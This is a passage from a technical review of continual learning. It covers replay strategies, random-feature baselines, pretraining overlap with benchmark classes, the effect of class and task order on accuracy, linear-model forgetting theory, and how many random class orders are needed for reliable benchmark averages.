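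How a program draws images from the buffer seems to matter only when it replays few at a time. *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026) trained a pretrained ViT-B/16 on versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R with highly imbalanced classes. With eight stored images per batch, its drawing rule raised average accuracy over independent random draws by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on ImageNet-R. With 32, there was no clear difference. Cycling through the buffer worked about as well as the new rule.

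ImageNet-R leaves more room for improvement than CIFAR-100, but how much depends on which joint-training result is used for comparison. *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (2026) reports a final accuracy of 80.0% for its method, FACET, in tasks of ten classes without replay. McDonnell and colleagues' joint training reached 86.6%, so FACET makes about 50% more errors. *The Geometry Is the Memory* reports 81.7% for joint training with LoRA for three passes, only 1.7 points above FACET, but warns that its joint results are not upper bounds.

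### Random features that rival joint training

*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) asks whether networks trained on a stream learn useful features at all. Its method, RanDumb, uses no trained features. It draws random vectors ω once and turns an image's pixel values *x* into 25,000 numbers of the form cos(ω·*x*) and sin(ω·*x*). From these numbers, *z*(*x*), it computes an average μ_k for each class and one covariance matrix *S*, which records how the numbers vary together. A test image goes to the class with the smallest distance

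$$d_k(x) = (z(x)-\mu_k)^\top S^{-1} (z(x)-\mu_k)$$

In the main test, classes arrive one at a time and the program processes each image once. The table gives final accuracy in percent. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and miniImageNet here has 100 ImageNet classes at 32 × 32 pixels. PEC, by Zając and colleagues, was the best earlier method.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
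|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay, 500 images | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| PEC | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| RanDumb | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| Joint training, one pass | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

On MNIST, RanDumb matches joint training, and on CIFAR-100 it reaches 87% of the joint accuracy. The paper concludes that these benchmarks are too restrictive to show the benefit of better features. One could also argue that they barely test continual learning, since a method that never learns features in sequence does almost as well as one trained on all the classes together.

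The main objection is that the joint-training baseline is weak. It reaches 33.0% after one pass over CIFAR-100, less than half of what Rebuffi and colleagues' joint network reached with many passes. In the usual ten-task test, which also allows many passes, iCaRL reaches 49.5% and RanDumb 28.6%. Stored images also help in the online tests, where GDumb outperforms RanDumb on CIFAR-10 when it stores 1,000 of them. The RanDumb paper limits its claims to online learning and small buffers.

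RanDumb's memory use weakens the comparison further. Its covariance matrix for 25,000 random features has 625 million entries, which take up 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes each, about 16 times the size of the CIFAR-100 training set. With 1,000 random features, the matrix takes up 4 megabytes, as much as 1,300 images, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls by seven points to about 21.6%. In a slightly easier online test with ten classes per task, experience replay reached 15.7% with 1,000 stored images and SS-IL reached 26.0%. At similar memory, random features still beat plain replay but not the best replay method.

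The inference therefore holds for single-pass tests with tiny buffers, where hardly any method learns good features, but not for the ordinary ten-task benchmark. It partly holds for pretrained networks on CIFAR-100. The paper's classifier, applied to frozen ViT-B/16 features with classes added one at a time, reached 86.8%, compared with 93.8% for joint training. On ImageNet-R, the figures were 64.9% and 86.6%, so better methods could still improve accuracy substantially.

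### Are the new classes new?

A network may have been pretrained on the classes that a benchmark presents as new. For example, *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* (2026) uses ImageNet-R to test a network pretrained on ImageNet-1000, which contains labelled photographs of all 200 ImageNet-R classes. CIFAR-100 also overlaps with ImageNet. According to *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025), Kim and colleagues removed 389 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in 2022 because these were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, then pretrained a network on the other 611.

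The choice of pretraining data affects accuracy. In the RanDumb paper's one-class-at-a-time tests, classifying by class averages scored 62.5% on ImageNet-R with a network pretrained on ImageNet-1000 and 54.8% with one pretrained on ImageNet-21K. On CIFAR-100, the ImageNet-21K network did better, scoring 83.5% against 78.3%. The ImageNet-1000 network probably did better on ImageNet-R partly because its pretraining was more concentrated on that dataset's classes.

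*CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) tested the extreme case, in which CLIP is given the class names and no further training. CLIP outperformed the continual-learning methods of the time, though the paper acknowledges that CLIP may have seen some of the classes in pretraining. CLIP could not forget because its weights did not change, so its score measures how well its pretraining covered the classes.

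Duplicate images are a separate problem from familiar classes, and a less serious one. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that CLIP-type models were about 14 points more accurate on ImageNet test images that had near-copies in the pretraining data than on other test images. Widely copied images may be easier to classify, which could explain some of the difference. For CIFAR-100, *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) cites an estimate by CLIP's makers of about 5% overlap, which is too little to explain scores near 90%.

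Prior knowledge helps in practice, and users have no reason to give it up, but a high score that relies on it is weak evidence of how the method would handle unfamiliar classes. The difference can be large. On Stanford Cars, where the network must tell car models apart, McDonnell and colleagues got 37.7% with class averages and 77.7% with RanPAC, compared with 86.9% for joint training.

### Replay in language models

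Language models also lose abilities during further training, but the problem differs from learning disjoint classes. The model predicts tokens from the same vocabulary throughout, so new tasks don't add output weights, and old and new texts share many words and patterns. Researchers measure loss on held-out text or scores on various tasks rather than accuracy over a growing list of classes, so the results can't be compared with those on CIFAR-100.

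Self-generated replay also works beyond toy experiments. *Forgetting in Language Models* pretrained a model with 205 million weights on general text, then trained it on mathematics. A penalty on changes in the model's predictions for general text, similar in purpose to distillation, nearly eliminated forgetting. Text generated by the model worked about as well as the original data. LoRA, which trains fewer weights, learned less than ordinary training and forgot more. Replay couldn't fully protect small models that had little spare capacity after training on a lot of text.

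The same approach worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. Given only the start-of-text marker, the model generated passages resembling pretraining data. Replaying these passages while it learned a hardware description language prevented almost all of the drop in its average score on three knowledge and reasoning tests.

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, choose replay data according to what the model is forgetting. They adapt language models to legal or German text, scoring a pool of old and new passages at each step. An old passage's score is how much its loss has risen since the start, and a new passage's score is how much its loss exceeds that of a model already specialised in the new domain. The highest-scoring passages form the next batch. With a 12-billion-weight model, this method adapted to legal text as well as a fixed 10% share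 of replay did, with less forgetting. Loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and task scores dropped by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The method avoids a search for the best replay share but requires training the specialised model first.

Forgetting can occur even when the set of tasks never changes. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, study reinforcement learning in which a model repeatedly attempts a fixed set of problems and learns from its successful attempts. The problems and answers it learns from change as the model changes. To isolate this effect, they collected the successful answers from one run and trained fresh copies of the model on them, either in their original order or shuffled.

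Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 53.2% of programming problems at the first attempt with the original order and 57.0% with shuffling. The average fall from each problem's best earlier success rate was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 points with shuffling. Mixing in earlier answers reduced this fall in all six combinations of model and subject, but improved first-attempt success in only three. In reinforcement learning itself, replaying successful answers also reduced forgetting, and the models could solve more problems within 64 attempts.

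## How much does the order of the classes matter?

In the most direct test on CIFAR-100, changing the class order moved the final accuracy of the two best replay methods by two or three points, and that of weaker methods by up to eight. Scores from early tasks depend far more on the order, because it determines which classes the network has to tell apart at that stage.

### Two kinds of reshuffling

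Papers use "random task order" for two different procedures. Some researchers shuffle all the classes and cut the list into tasks, so maples and oaks may share a task in one run but not in the next. Others fix the tasks once and shuffle only the sequence in which they arrive. For 100 classes in ten tasks of ten, the two procedures can produce

$$\frac{100!}{(10!)^{10}} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{92} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10! = 3{,}628{,}800$$

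different orders. The division by 10! for each task is there because the order of classes within a task makes no difference when the program shuffles that task's images.

Shuffling the classes changes which ones share a task, while shuffling fixed tasks does not. This can matter a great deal under replay. If maples and oaks share a task, the network learns to distinguish them using 500 images of each. If they don't, it has 500 images of one and perhaps 20 stored images of the other.

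There are too many possible orders of 100 classes to test them all, so researchers either use fewer classes (six classes, split into three tasks of two, can be arranged in only 90 ways) or pick a few orders that should differ as much as possible.

### Orders designed to be easy or hard

Masana, Twardowski and van de Weijer (2020), in *On Class Orderings for Incremental Learning*, took the second approach. They built their orders for CIFAR-100 as follows:

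1. Train a network on all 100 classes at once and record the confusion matrix *M*, where *M_ij* is the number of images of class *i* that the network labels as class *j*.
2. Choose a matrix of weights *W* that rewards confusion in certain positions. The score of an order is Σ *W_ij M_ij*, after arranging the rows and columns of *M* in that order.
3. Search for a high-scoring order by simulated annealing. This procedure makes random changes to the order and keeps those that raise the score. Early on it also accepts some that lower it, so that it doesn't get stuck.

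Large weights near the diagonal place easily confused classes next to each other, usually in the same task. Large weights in the corners put them at opposite ends of the sequence. In three further orders, easily confused classes share a task, and confusion within tasks stays equal, rises or falls over the sequence. For comparison, Masana and colleagues added a random order, an order that follows the 20 thematic groups of CIFAR-100, and the order from iCaRL's published code. That code fixes the random seed at 1993, and many later papers copied it to make their results comparable.

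They trained a 32-layer network from scratch on ten tasks of ten classes, with 20 exemplars per class, and ran every combination ten times. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) also received exemplars in these runs. The table gives mean final accuracy in percent.

| Class order | LwF | LUCIR | iCaRL | IL2M | BiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.8 | 27.2 | 33.8 | 38.2 | 39.3 |
| iCaRL's code | 27.3 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 37.9 | 40.1 |
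| Thematic groups | 26.5 | 26.2 | 32.8 | 38.6 | 39.3 |
| Confused classes adjacent | 32.6 | 28.9 | 35.4 | 38.5 | 37.5 |
| Confused classes far apart | 25.4 | 27.7 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 40.1 |
| Equal confusion within tasks | 31.6 | 31.9 | 35.4 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Rising confusion | 29.4 | 28.5 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 37.8 |
| Falling confusion | 29.9 | 29.1 | 28.0 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| Best minus worst | 7.8 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

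No order suits every method. Keeping confused classes far apart ties for BiC's best result but gives IL2M its worst. Masana and colleagues conclude that the order can change the ranking of methods. It does, but BiC and IL2M take the first two places under all eight orders, and iCaRL comes third under seven of them. Under the eighth, falling confusion, iCaRL drops to last place, behind LwF. The other changes are swaps between BiC and IL2M or between LwF and LUCIR, whose scores are often close.

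Some of the spread is also noise. Scores for the same method and order typically varied by two or three points from run to run, so even if all eight orders were equally good, the best and worst averages would differ by about two points. IL2M's spread is no larger than that, and BiC's is only slightly larger. The spreads for LwF and iCaRL are too large to be noise alone.

With exemplars, LwF scored almost eight points higher when easily confused classes were next to each other than when the order was random. Without exemplars, this order was among the worst for both LwF and fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a network with a small buffer learns difficult distinctions best within a task, where it has every image of both classes, while a network without a buffer retains little beyond the latest task and does better if the classes in that task are easy to tell apart.

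### Early scores vary much more

The next table shows the gap between the best and worst order, in percentage points, at the three stages that Masana and colleagues report.

| Stage | LwF | LUCIR | iCaRL | IL2M | BiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 2 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 22.3 | 23.2 | 28.5 |
| After task 5 | 5.6 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| After task 10 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

After two tasks, BiC scores 69.7% when the classes are ordered by rising confusion and 41.2% when they are ordered by falling confusion. After ten tasks, the scores are 37.8% and 37.2%. The test after two tasks covers only 20 classes, which are easier or harder depending on the order, while the test after ten covers the same 100 classes in either order. Most of the early difference therefore reflects how hard the test is rather than how much BiC forgets.

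Average incremental accuracy is also sensitive to class order because it includes the early tests. BiC averages 53.3% over the three stages in the table with rising confusion and 38.5% with falling confusion. It ends at nearly the same accuracy with both orders, so a reader who saw only the averages would overestimate the effect of order on its final performance.

### Changing the sequence of fixed tasks

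Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, changed only the order of the tasks. They began with sets of three artificial tasks that involved classifying striped patterns. Swapping the last two tasks changed average forgetting by 11 percentage points and average accuracy by 6. With six random tasks, a new order changed both scores significantly more than a new seed did.

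Bell and Lawrence then asked whether they could predict a good sequence of tasks. They treated each task as a point, with similar tasks close together, so that a sequence is a path that visits every point once. The longest path caused less forgetting than the shortest, although they had expected the shortest to cause the least because it moves between similar tasks.

For real images they needed a distance that they could compute from a network, and used

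$$c(j,k) = g_k^\top H_j\, g_k$$

Here *g_k* is the gradient of the new task's loss, measured in a network trained on the old task *j*, and *H_j* contains the second derivatives of the old task's loss. A large value means the old loss curves sharply in the direction of training on the new task. The table gives the change in average forgetting, in percentage points, when the tasks follow the longest path by this measure.

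| Data | Compared with the shortest path | Compared with a random path |
|---|---|---|
| Striped patterns | −6.5 | −2.1 |
| MNIST | −9.8 | −5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, five tasks | −10.5 | −4.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ten tasks | −3.5 | −2.6 |

(The paper's text gives 1.1 points for CIFAR-10 in the first column, but the separate comparisons with random paths add up to 10.6.)

The longest path beat the shortest on all four datasets, but it was significantly better than a random path only on MNIST. Someone who would otherwise shuffle the tasks can expect only a small gain. The effect was smaller with ten tasks than with five, although the two tests used different datasets.

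Li and Hiratani analysed a linear model in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) and reached a similar rule. Adjacent tasks should be dissimilar, and the sequence should run from the least typical task to the most typical. They report consistent improvements from these rules on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning* (2025) instead selects a sequence by estimating how much earlier tasks will help with later ones.

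The experiments of Bell and Lawrence were not class-incremental. Each task was a choice between two classes, and all the tasks shared one output, so the network never had to choose among all the classes it had seen. Some class-incremental papers recommend the opposite order, with similar tasks in succession. But as Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, those papers also changed which classes shared a task, so their results don't isolate the effect of task order.

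### Every order of five classes

In *Learning to Learn*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a small class-incremental problem in every possible order. They used five classes from each of three datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), which gives 5! = 120 orders per dataset. The classes arrived one at a time, and the program processed each image once. The network's feature layers were pretrained on other classes and frozen.

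With fine-tuning, average accuracy ranged from 19% to 26% depending on the order. Singh and colleagues call this a strong influence. But a network that recognised only one of the five classes would score 20%, so even with the best order, the fine-tuned network forgot nearly everything.

Their main score has a similar problem. It combines the average accuracy α with the drop β in accuracy on the first class:

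$$F = \frac{2}{\beta + 1/\alpha}$$

The best and worst orders differed by 0.07 to 0.09 on this scale. Two useless networks can differ by about as much. A network that classifies only the first class correctly has α = 0.2 and β = 0, and scores 0.40. One that classifies only the last class correctly has the same α but β = 1, and scores 0.33.

The order effects also appeared with replay, but Singh and colleagues advise caution about this result because replayed images of old classes disrupt the order being tested. Replay makes the data more like a shuffled mixture, so it should weaken the effect of order.

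The paper also includes an online experiment in which 242 people learned five families of invented three-dimensional objects, starting with two families and adding one at a time. There are 60 possible orders, so each had about four participants. The orders that worked best for people were more similar to those that worked best for the algorithms than random orders were. However, four people per order is too few to rank the orders reliably, and the paper's program for designing orders agreed with the human results only slightly better than chance.

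### Small effects, and effects of the first task

Not every study finds that the order matters much. *Analysis of the impact of class ordering in class incremental image classification* reports that the order had no great effect on its method's performance. Task complexity mattered more, and starting with more classes usually helped.

A large order effect can also come from a single task. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, trained networks to predict where road users would go next. They ran all 24 orders of four tasks, one for each type of road layout, with four methods and three repetitions, for a total of 288 runs. Task order explained 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in the error on each task just after learning it, and the choice of first task accounted for 90% to 99% of that effect.

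The cause was one small task, with about 5,400 training records compared with 50,000 to 134,000 for the others. The network's average error on this task was 21.5 metres when it came first, and 3.3, 1.9 and 1.2 metres when it came second, third and fourth. By the end of training, the error was about one metre wherever the task came. After the first stage, changing the order made about as much difference as repeating a run.

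The four methods ranked in reverse order on two sequences that differed only in their last two tasks. Li and colleagues traced the reversal mainly to errors on the first task, which was the same in both sequences, so most of it was due to chance. Without repeated runs, it would have looked like a strong effect of task order.

This was a prediction problem with no new classes, and splitting CIFAR-100 into equal tasks does not produce such a tiny first task. It still gives a reason to report first-task accuracy separately and to measure how much results vary when the order stays the same.

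### Methods that resist changes of order

*Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats sensitivity to class order as a fault that a method should correct. The researchers find that this sensitivity is particularly strong when successive classes are similar. They conclude from their analysis that a model is more robust when it learns classes in groups of dissimilar classes, and their method, GDDSG, forms such groups.

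Separating similar classes does not help every method. In experiments by Masana and colleagues, LwF and iCaRL did better when confused classes were placed next to each other. This need not conflict with the GDDSG result, because GDDSG forms its groups as part of the method, whereas a benchmark task is a batch of data given to the method.

Class order has little effect on the final accuracy of some methods, even though they weren't designed for this. A classifier that uses class averages of frozen features reaches the same final accuracy in any order, and the order affects RanPAC's final accuracy only by determining which classes are in the first task. Intermediate scores for both still vary with the order because the early tests cover different classes.

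A network that always forgets everything except the latest task has a small spread between class orders, so a small spread alone is not a merit. BiC and IL2M are more impressive because they have both the smallest spreads and the highest accuracies in the CIFAR-100 comparison.

### Why sequence matters in a linear model

Linear models are simple enough for researchers to prove what different orders do. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) consider a model with *d* weights that learns regression tasks one after another. Each task *m* consists of inputs *X_m* and target values *y_m*. The model has more weights than a task can determine, so many weight vectors fit each task perfectly. Their key assumption is that at least one vector, *w*\*, fits all the tasks.

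Training starts from the current weights and continues until the new task's error is zero. Gradient descent then ends at the nearest weight vector that fits the new task. Geometrically, it projects the weights onto that task's set of solutions:

$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*)$$

where *P_t* is the projection for the task learned at step *t*. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the weights never move away from *w*\*. They can still move in a direction that raises the error on earlier tasks.

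An example with two weights shows how much the order can matter. Suppose there are ten tasks, each solved by every point on a straight line through *w*\*, and the lines are at angles of 0°, 10° and so on up to 90°. The squared error on a task is the squared distance from the weights to its line. After the first task, the weights lie on the 0° line at a distance of 1 from *w*\*.

If the tasks arrive in order of angle, each projection turns the weights by 10° and multiplies their distance from *w*\* by cos 10° = 0.985. After the last task, the distance is 0.87, and the weights lie on the 90° line, as far from the first task's line as they can be at that distance. The squared error is 0.76 on the first task and averages 0.38 over all ten. If the 90° task comes second, the projection puts the weights at *w*\*, and the model then fits all ten tasks regardless of the order of the rest.

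Small turns between similar tasks remove little of the error, whereas a large turn removes most of it. In the example, a 10° turn removes 3% of the squared distance, while a turn between two tasks chosen at random removes 38% on average. This may be why sequences with dissimilar neighbours did better in the experiments with neural networks, and it also suggests why random sequences do fairly well.

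### What the theorems say about random and greedy orders

Evron and colleagues measured forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks learned so far, and called an order catastrophic if the worst-case forgetting didn't approach zero as training went on. They proved that an arbitrary order can be catastrophic, but that no order is if it repeats the tasks in a cycle or draws them at random with repetition. This left open whether the randomness or the repetition helped.

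Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) settled the question in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*. They showed that learning one task to convergence is equivalent to a single step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss, which let them use the mathematics of that method. If each task appears once, in random order, the expected forgetting after *k* tasks is no greater than either of two bounds,

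$$\frac{7\,\|w^*\|^2R^2}{(k-1)^{1/4}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(d+1-\bar r)\,\|w^*\|^2R^2}{k-1}$$

where *r̄* is the average number of weights that a task determines and *R* measures the size of the inputs. Both bounds shrink to zero as *k* grows, so a random order prevents catastrophic forgetting in long sequences, with no replay and no repeated task.

The sequences have to be very long for this to guarantee anything. The weights never get further from *w*\* than where they started, so forgetting can't exceed half of ‖*w*\*‖²*R*² in any order. The first bound falls below that level only after more than 38,000 tasks. The second falls below it sooner, but only if each task determines almost all the weights. Tsipory and colleagues cite a newer bound of 13/√*k*, on a scale where the maximum is 1, which becomes informative after 169 tasks. Neither the first bound nor this newer one is informative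 for a benchmark with ten or twenty tasks.

Tsipory and colleagues then tested whether always choosing the most dissimilar remaining task works better than a random order. One of their two greedy rules picks the task whose solutions are furthest from the current weights, and the other picks the task with the largest current error. On 50 random regression tasks, both rules reduced the average error faster than random orders did. They also did better on 50 two-class tasks from CIFAR-100, where training changed only an output layer on top of frozen features.

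In the worst case, however, both rules fail. For any *d* of at least 30, Tsipory and colleagues construct *d* − 1 tasks on which both greedy sequences end with an average loss of at least

$$\frac{1}{8} - \frac{1}{4d}$$

on the same scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 weights and 999 tasks, that is about 0.125. A greedy rule can use up the large turns early and leave a long run of small ones, during which the model gradually loses what it had learned. The failure disappears if the rule may choose the same task again. Starting with greedy choices and switching to random ones when the steps become small also avoids it.

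| Order | Can forgetting persist in the worst case? | Bound on the error, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Yes | – |
| Cyclic, *T* tasks repeated | No | *T*²/√*k* |
| Random, with repetition | No | 1/√*k* |
| Random, each task once | No | 1/√*k* |
| Greedy, each task once | Yes | – |
| Greedy, with repetition | No | 1/∛*k* |

### From linear models to class-incremental learning

The main obstacle to applying these results is that no task in the models introduces new classes. Tsipory and colleagues describe their setting as domain-incremental, meaning that the inputs change from task to task but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. They leave the class-incremental case to future work. Evron and colleagues extend their bound to linear classification, but all their tasks share the same two labels. The models also assume that one solution fits every task, which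 is a smaller obstacle. A large network trained on all the classes of CIFAR-100 at once can fit nearly all its training images, so a joint solution more or less exists.

A low error on each task separately doesn't guarantee that a network can tell apart classes from different tasks. The theorems also concern training error in models with fixed features, whereas a deep network's features change with every task. The geometric picture is a reasonable guide to why order matters, but the rates don't predict how much a network will forget in a ten-task run on CIFAR-100.

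Evron and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that random orders may "contaminate" benchmarks, because a method could get credit for reducing forgetting when the shuffling reduced it. They cite an experiment in which each task contained a random subset of the classes, and a network with no countermeasure forgot less as tasks accumulated. But classes could return in later tasks there, so repetition may account for much of the benefit. When each class appears in only one of ten tasks, a network fine-tuned in a random order still forgets almost everything. Their other objection, which applies more directly to ordinary benchmarks, is that tests on shuffled classes may miss a harder case. Real data often change gradually, and in the linear model gradual sequences can cause the most forgetting.

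## What does an average over random class orders establish?

An average over a few random class orders estimates a method's average accuracy over all possible orders. Three orders give a very rough estimate, and ten give a much better one. When two methods run on the same orders, researchers can often measure the difference between them more precisely than either method's average.

### What the average estimates

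Let *A*(ω, ξ) be the accuracy of one complete run. Here ω is the class order, and ξ stands for everything else that chance decides, such as the initial weights. With Ω for the set of all possible orders, the target is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{\omega\in\Omega} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,[A(\omega,\xi)]$$

*A* can be last accuracy or average incremental accuracy. For CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the sum has about 2.4 × 10⁹² terms, so researchers can only sample its terms.

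If a researcher shuffles fixed tasks instead of classes, the average applies only to that grouping of classes into tasks. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025), for example, averages over five random sequences of tasks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

Giving every order the same weight is also a choice. In their study of traffic forecasting, Li and colleagues replace the equal weight 1/|Ω| with a weight *q*(ω) that the researcher must declare and that could favour the orders most likely in practice. They tried weights based on whether the jumps between successive tasks grew or shrank over the sequence, and the ranking of the four algorithms did not change.

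### From one order to fifty

Rebuffi and colleagues ran their CIFAR-100 benchmark with ten class orders, but many later papers use only the order that seed 1993 produces in iCaRL's code. In *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, Zhou and colleagues call this the typical protocol and cite eight papers for it, including those that introduced LUCIR, BiC, weight aligning and DER.

Using the same class order in every paper makes results comparable, but it can't show how much a score depends on the order. If that order happens to suit one method, the method benefits in every paper. Years of development on one order may also have favoured methods that do well on it.

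According to *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), papers that vary the class order usually average over three to five orders, often with the seeds 0, 42 and 1993. Cha and Cho used five orders for each evaluation, and *Read Between the Layers* (2023) used the five seeds from 1993 to 1997. Larger samples are possible when runs take little compute. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) drew 50 random task sequences for each type of data.

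### How precise is the mean?

Suppose a researcher draws *n* orders at random and runs each once. Every run has expected accuracy μ, so the sample mean does too, whatever *n* is. In statistical terms, it is unbiased. If single runs have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the mean, which measures how far it typically falls from μ, is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In practice, σ is unknown, so the researcher uses the sample standard deviation *s*. A 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus *t*·*s*/√*n*, where *t* comes from Student's distribution and allows for the error in *s*. This assumes that accuracies are roughly normally distributed, as Lai and colleagues found when they ran all 90 orders of a six-class problem.

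The next table uses *s* = 3.7 points, the figure that Masana and colleagues report for iCaRL's final accuracy under the heading "random".

| Orders | *t* | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 9.2 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ± 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ± 2.6 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ± 1.7 |
| 50 | 2.01 | ± 1.1 |

With three orders, more than half of the interval's width comes from not knowing σ. If σ were known to be 3.7, the interval would be only ± 4.2. The true σ could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the standard deviation computed from three orders. With ten orders, that range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the computed value.

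Papers often print a mean followed by "±" and the standard deviation, *s*, which is easy to mistake for a confidence interval. The confidence interval is about 2.5 times as wide as the printed range with three orders and about 0.7 times as wide with ten. Lai and colleagues describe the usual three-seed protocol as dividing the sum of squared deviations by three. This makes *s* 18% smaller than dividing by two, which gives an unbiased estimate of the variance.

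A small sample of class orders can show no variation at all. In the six-class test on CIFAR-100, iCaRL scored 43.0% with each of the three usual seeds, so an interval computed from those scores would have zero width. Over all 90 orders, its accuracy ranged from 36.3% to 53.3%.

An average over a few freshly sampled random class orders is unbiased, although Lai and colleagues describe it as biased, because every order is equally likely to be drawn. The average of three orders can be far from μ, but these errors average out over repeated samples. Their criticism applies better to reusing the same three seeds. If those orders happen to be easy for a method, every paper that uses them overstates its accuracy in the same way, and combining their results doesn't remove the error.

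Researchers can also work out in advance how many orders they need. If earlier work shows that σ is about 4 points, an interval of ± 2 points requires

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 4}{2}\right)^2 \approx 15.4$$

or 16 orders. If they must estimate σ from the same runs, about 18 are necessary. Halving the interval requires about four times as many.

### Why the number of possible orders does not matter

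The standard error of the average depends on how many class orders are sampled, not on how many exist, so it doesn't matter that ten orders are a tiny fraction of the 10⁹² possible. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as precise for a country of 300 million as for one of 10 million.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar guarantee without assuming anything about the distribution. Write accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1. For any random variable *X* in that range with mean μ, Hoeffding's lemma states that

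$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(X-\mu)}\big] \le e^{s^2/8}$$

for every number *s* (here an arbitrary positive number, not the standard deviation). For the mean *Ā* of *n* independent runs, this limits the chance of an overestimate of ε or more:

$$P(\bar A - \mu \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-sn\varepsilon}\, e^{ns^2/8}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when *s* = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2*n*ε²). Underestimates have the same bound, so

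$$P(|\bar A - \mu| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep this probability below 5%, *n* must be at least ln(40)/(2ε²). For a margin of ten points, ε = 0.1 and *n* = 185. This number does not depend on the size of Ω. The inequality also holds if the researcher never draws the same order twice.

Lai and colleagues reach a very different number. For the same margin and the same 95% confidence, they conclude that 100 classes require about 20,000 orders. Their condition is

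$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2|\Omega|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where δ is the permitted probability of failure, and they treat the correction for sampling without replacement as negligible. The extra factor |Ω| is what one would need to guarantee a separate statement about every possible order at once. Estimating one mean requires only one statement. Even with that factor, the formula gives about 10,800 orders for ten tasks of ten classes. They get nearly twice as many because they approximate |Ω| by (*N*/e)ᴺ, where *N* is the number of classes, which ignores the fact that the order of classes within a task makes no difference.

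Hoeffding's bound requires far more class orders than most experiments need, because it must hold even for a method that scores 0% on half of the orders and 100% on the rest. The table compares the number of orders the bound requires with the number needed if σ is known to be 4 points and the mean is roughly normally distributed.

| Margin, in points | No assumption about the distribution | Standard deviation of 4 points |
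|---|---|---|
| ± 10 | 185 | 1 |
| ± 5 | 738 | 3 |
| ± 2 | 4,612 | 16 |
| ± 1 | 18,445 | 62 |

### Comparing methods on the same orders

The goal of most papers is to show that one method is better than another, so the researcher should run both on the same orders and analyse the differences. The following example gives final accuracies, in percent, for two invented methods on five orders.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
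|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 52 | 47 | 55 | 44 | 50 | 49.6 | 4.3 |
| Method B | 50 | 46 | 52 | 43 | 48 | 47.8 | 3.5 |
| A minus B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.84 |

If the two rows came from different orders, the interval for A's lead would be 1.8 ± 5.7 points, and B might well be the better method. But both methods find order 4 hard and order 3 easy. Subtracting one row from the other removes this shared variation, and the interval becomes

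$$1.8 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.84}{\sqrt{5}} = 1.8 \pm 1.0$$

Five orders are enough to detect A's lead, even though it is smaller than either method's standard deviation. Cha and Cho report that DER, FOSTER and MEMO differ by less than their standard deviations on the tuning classes. The separate averages alone can't establish a difference that small, but a paired analysis might still find one.

How much pairing helps depends on the correlation ρ between the two methods' scores:

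$$\sigma_{A-B}^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

When Masana and colleagues tested eight class orders on CIFAR-100, comparing methods on the same orders (pairing) reduced the variation after two tasks but not after ten. After two tasks, the standard deviation of average accuracy across orders was 8.4 points for BiC and 7.5 for IL2M, but only 2.5 for the difference between them. After ten tasks, the corresponding figures were 1.1, 0.6 and 1.4 points. The shared variation comes from the early tests, so pairing should help more with average incremental accuracy than with last accuracy. Most of these orders were designed to be unusual, so random ones would probably show a weaker effect.

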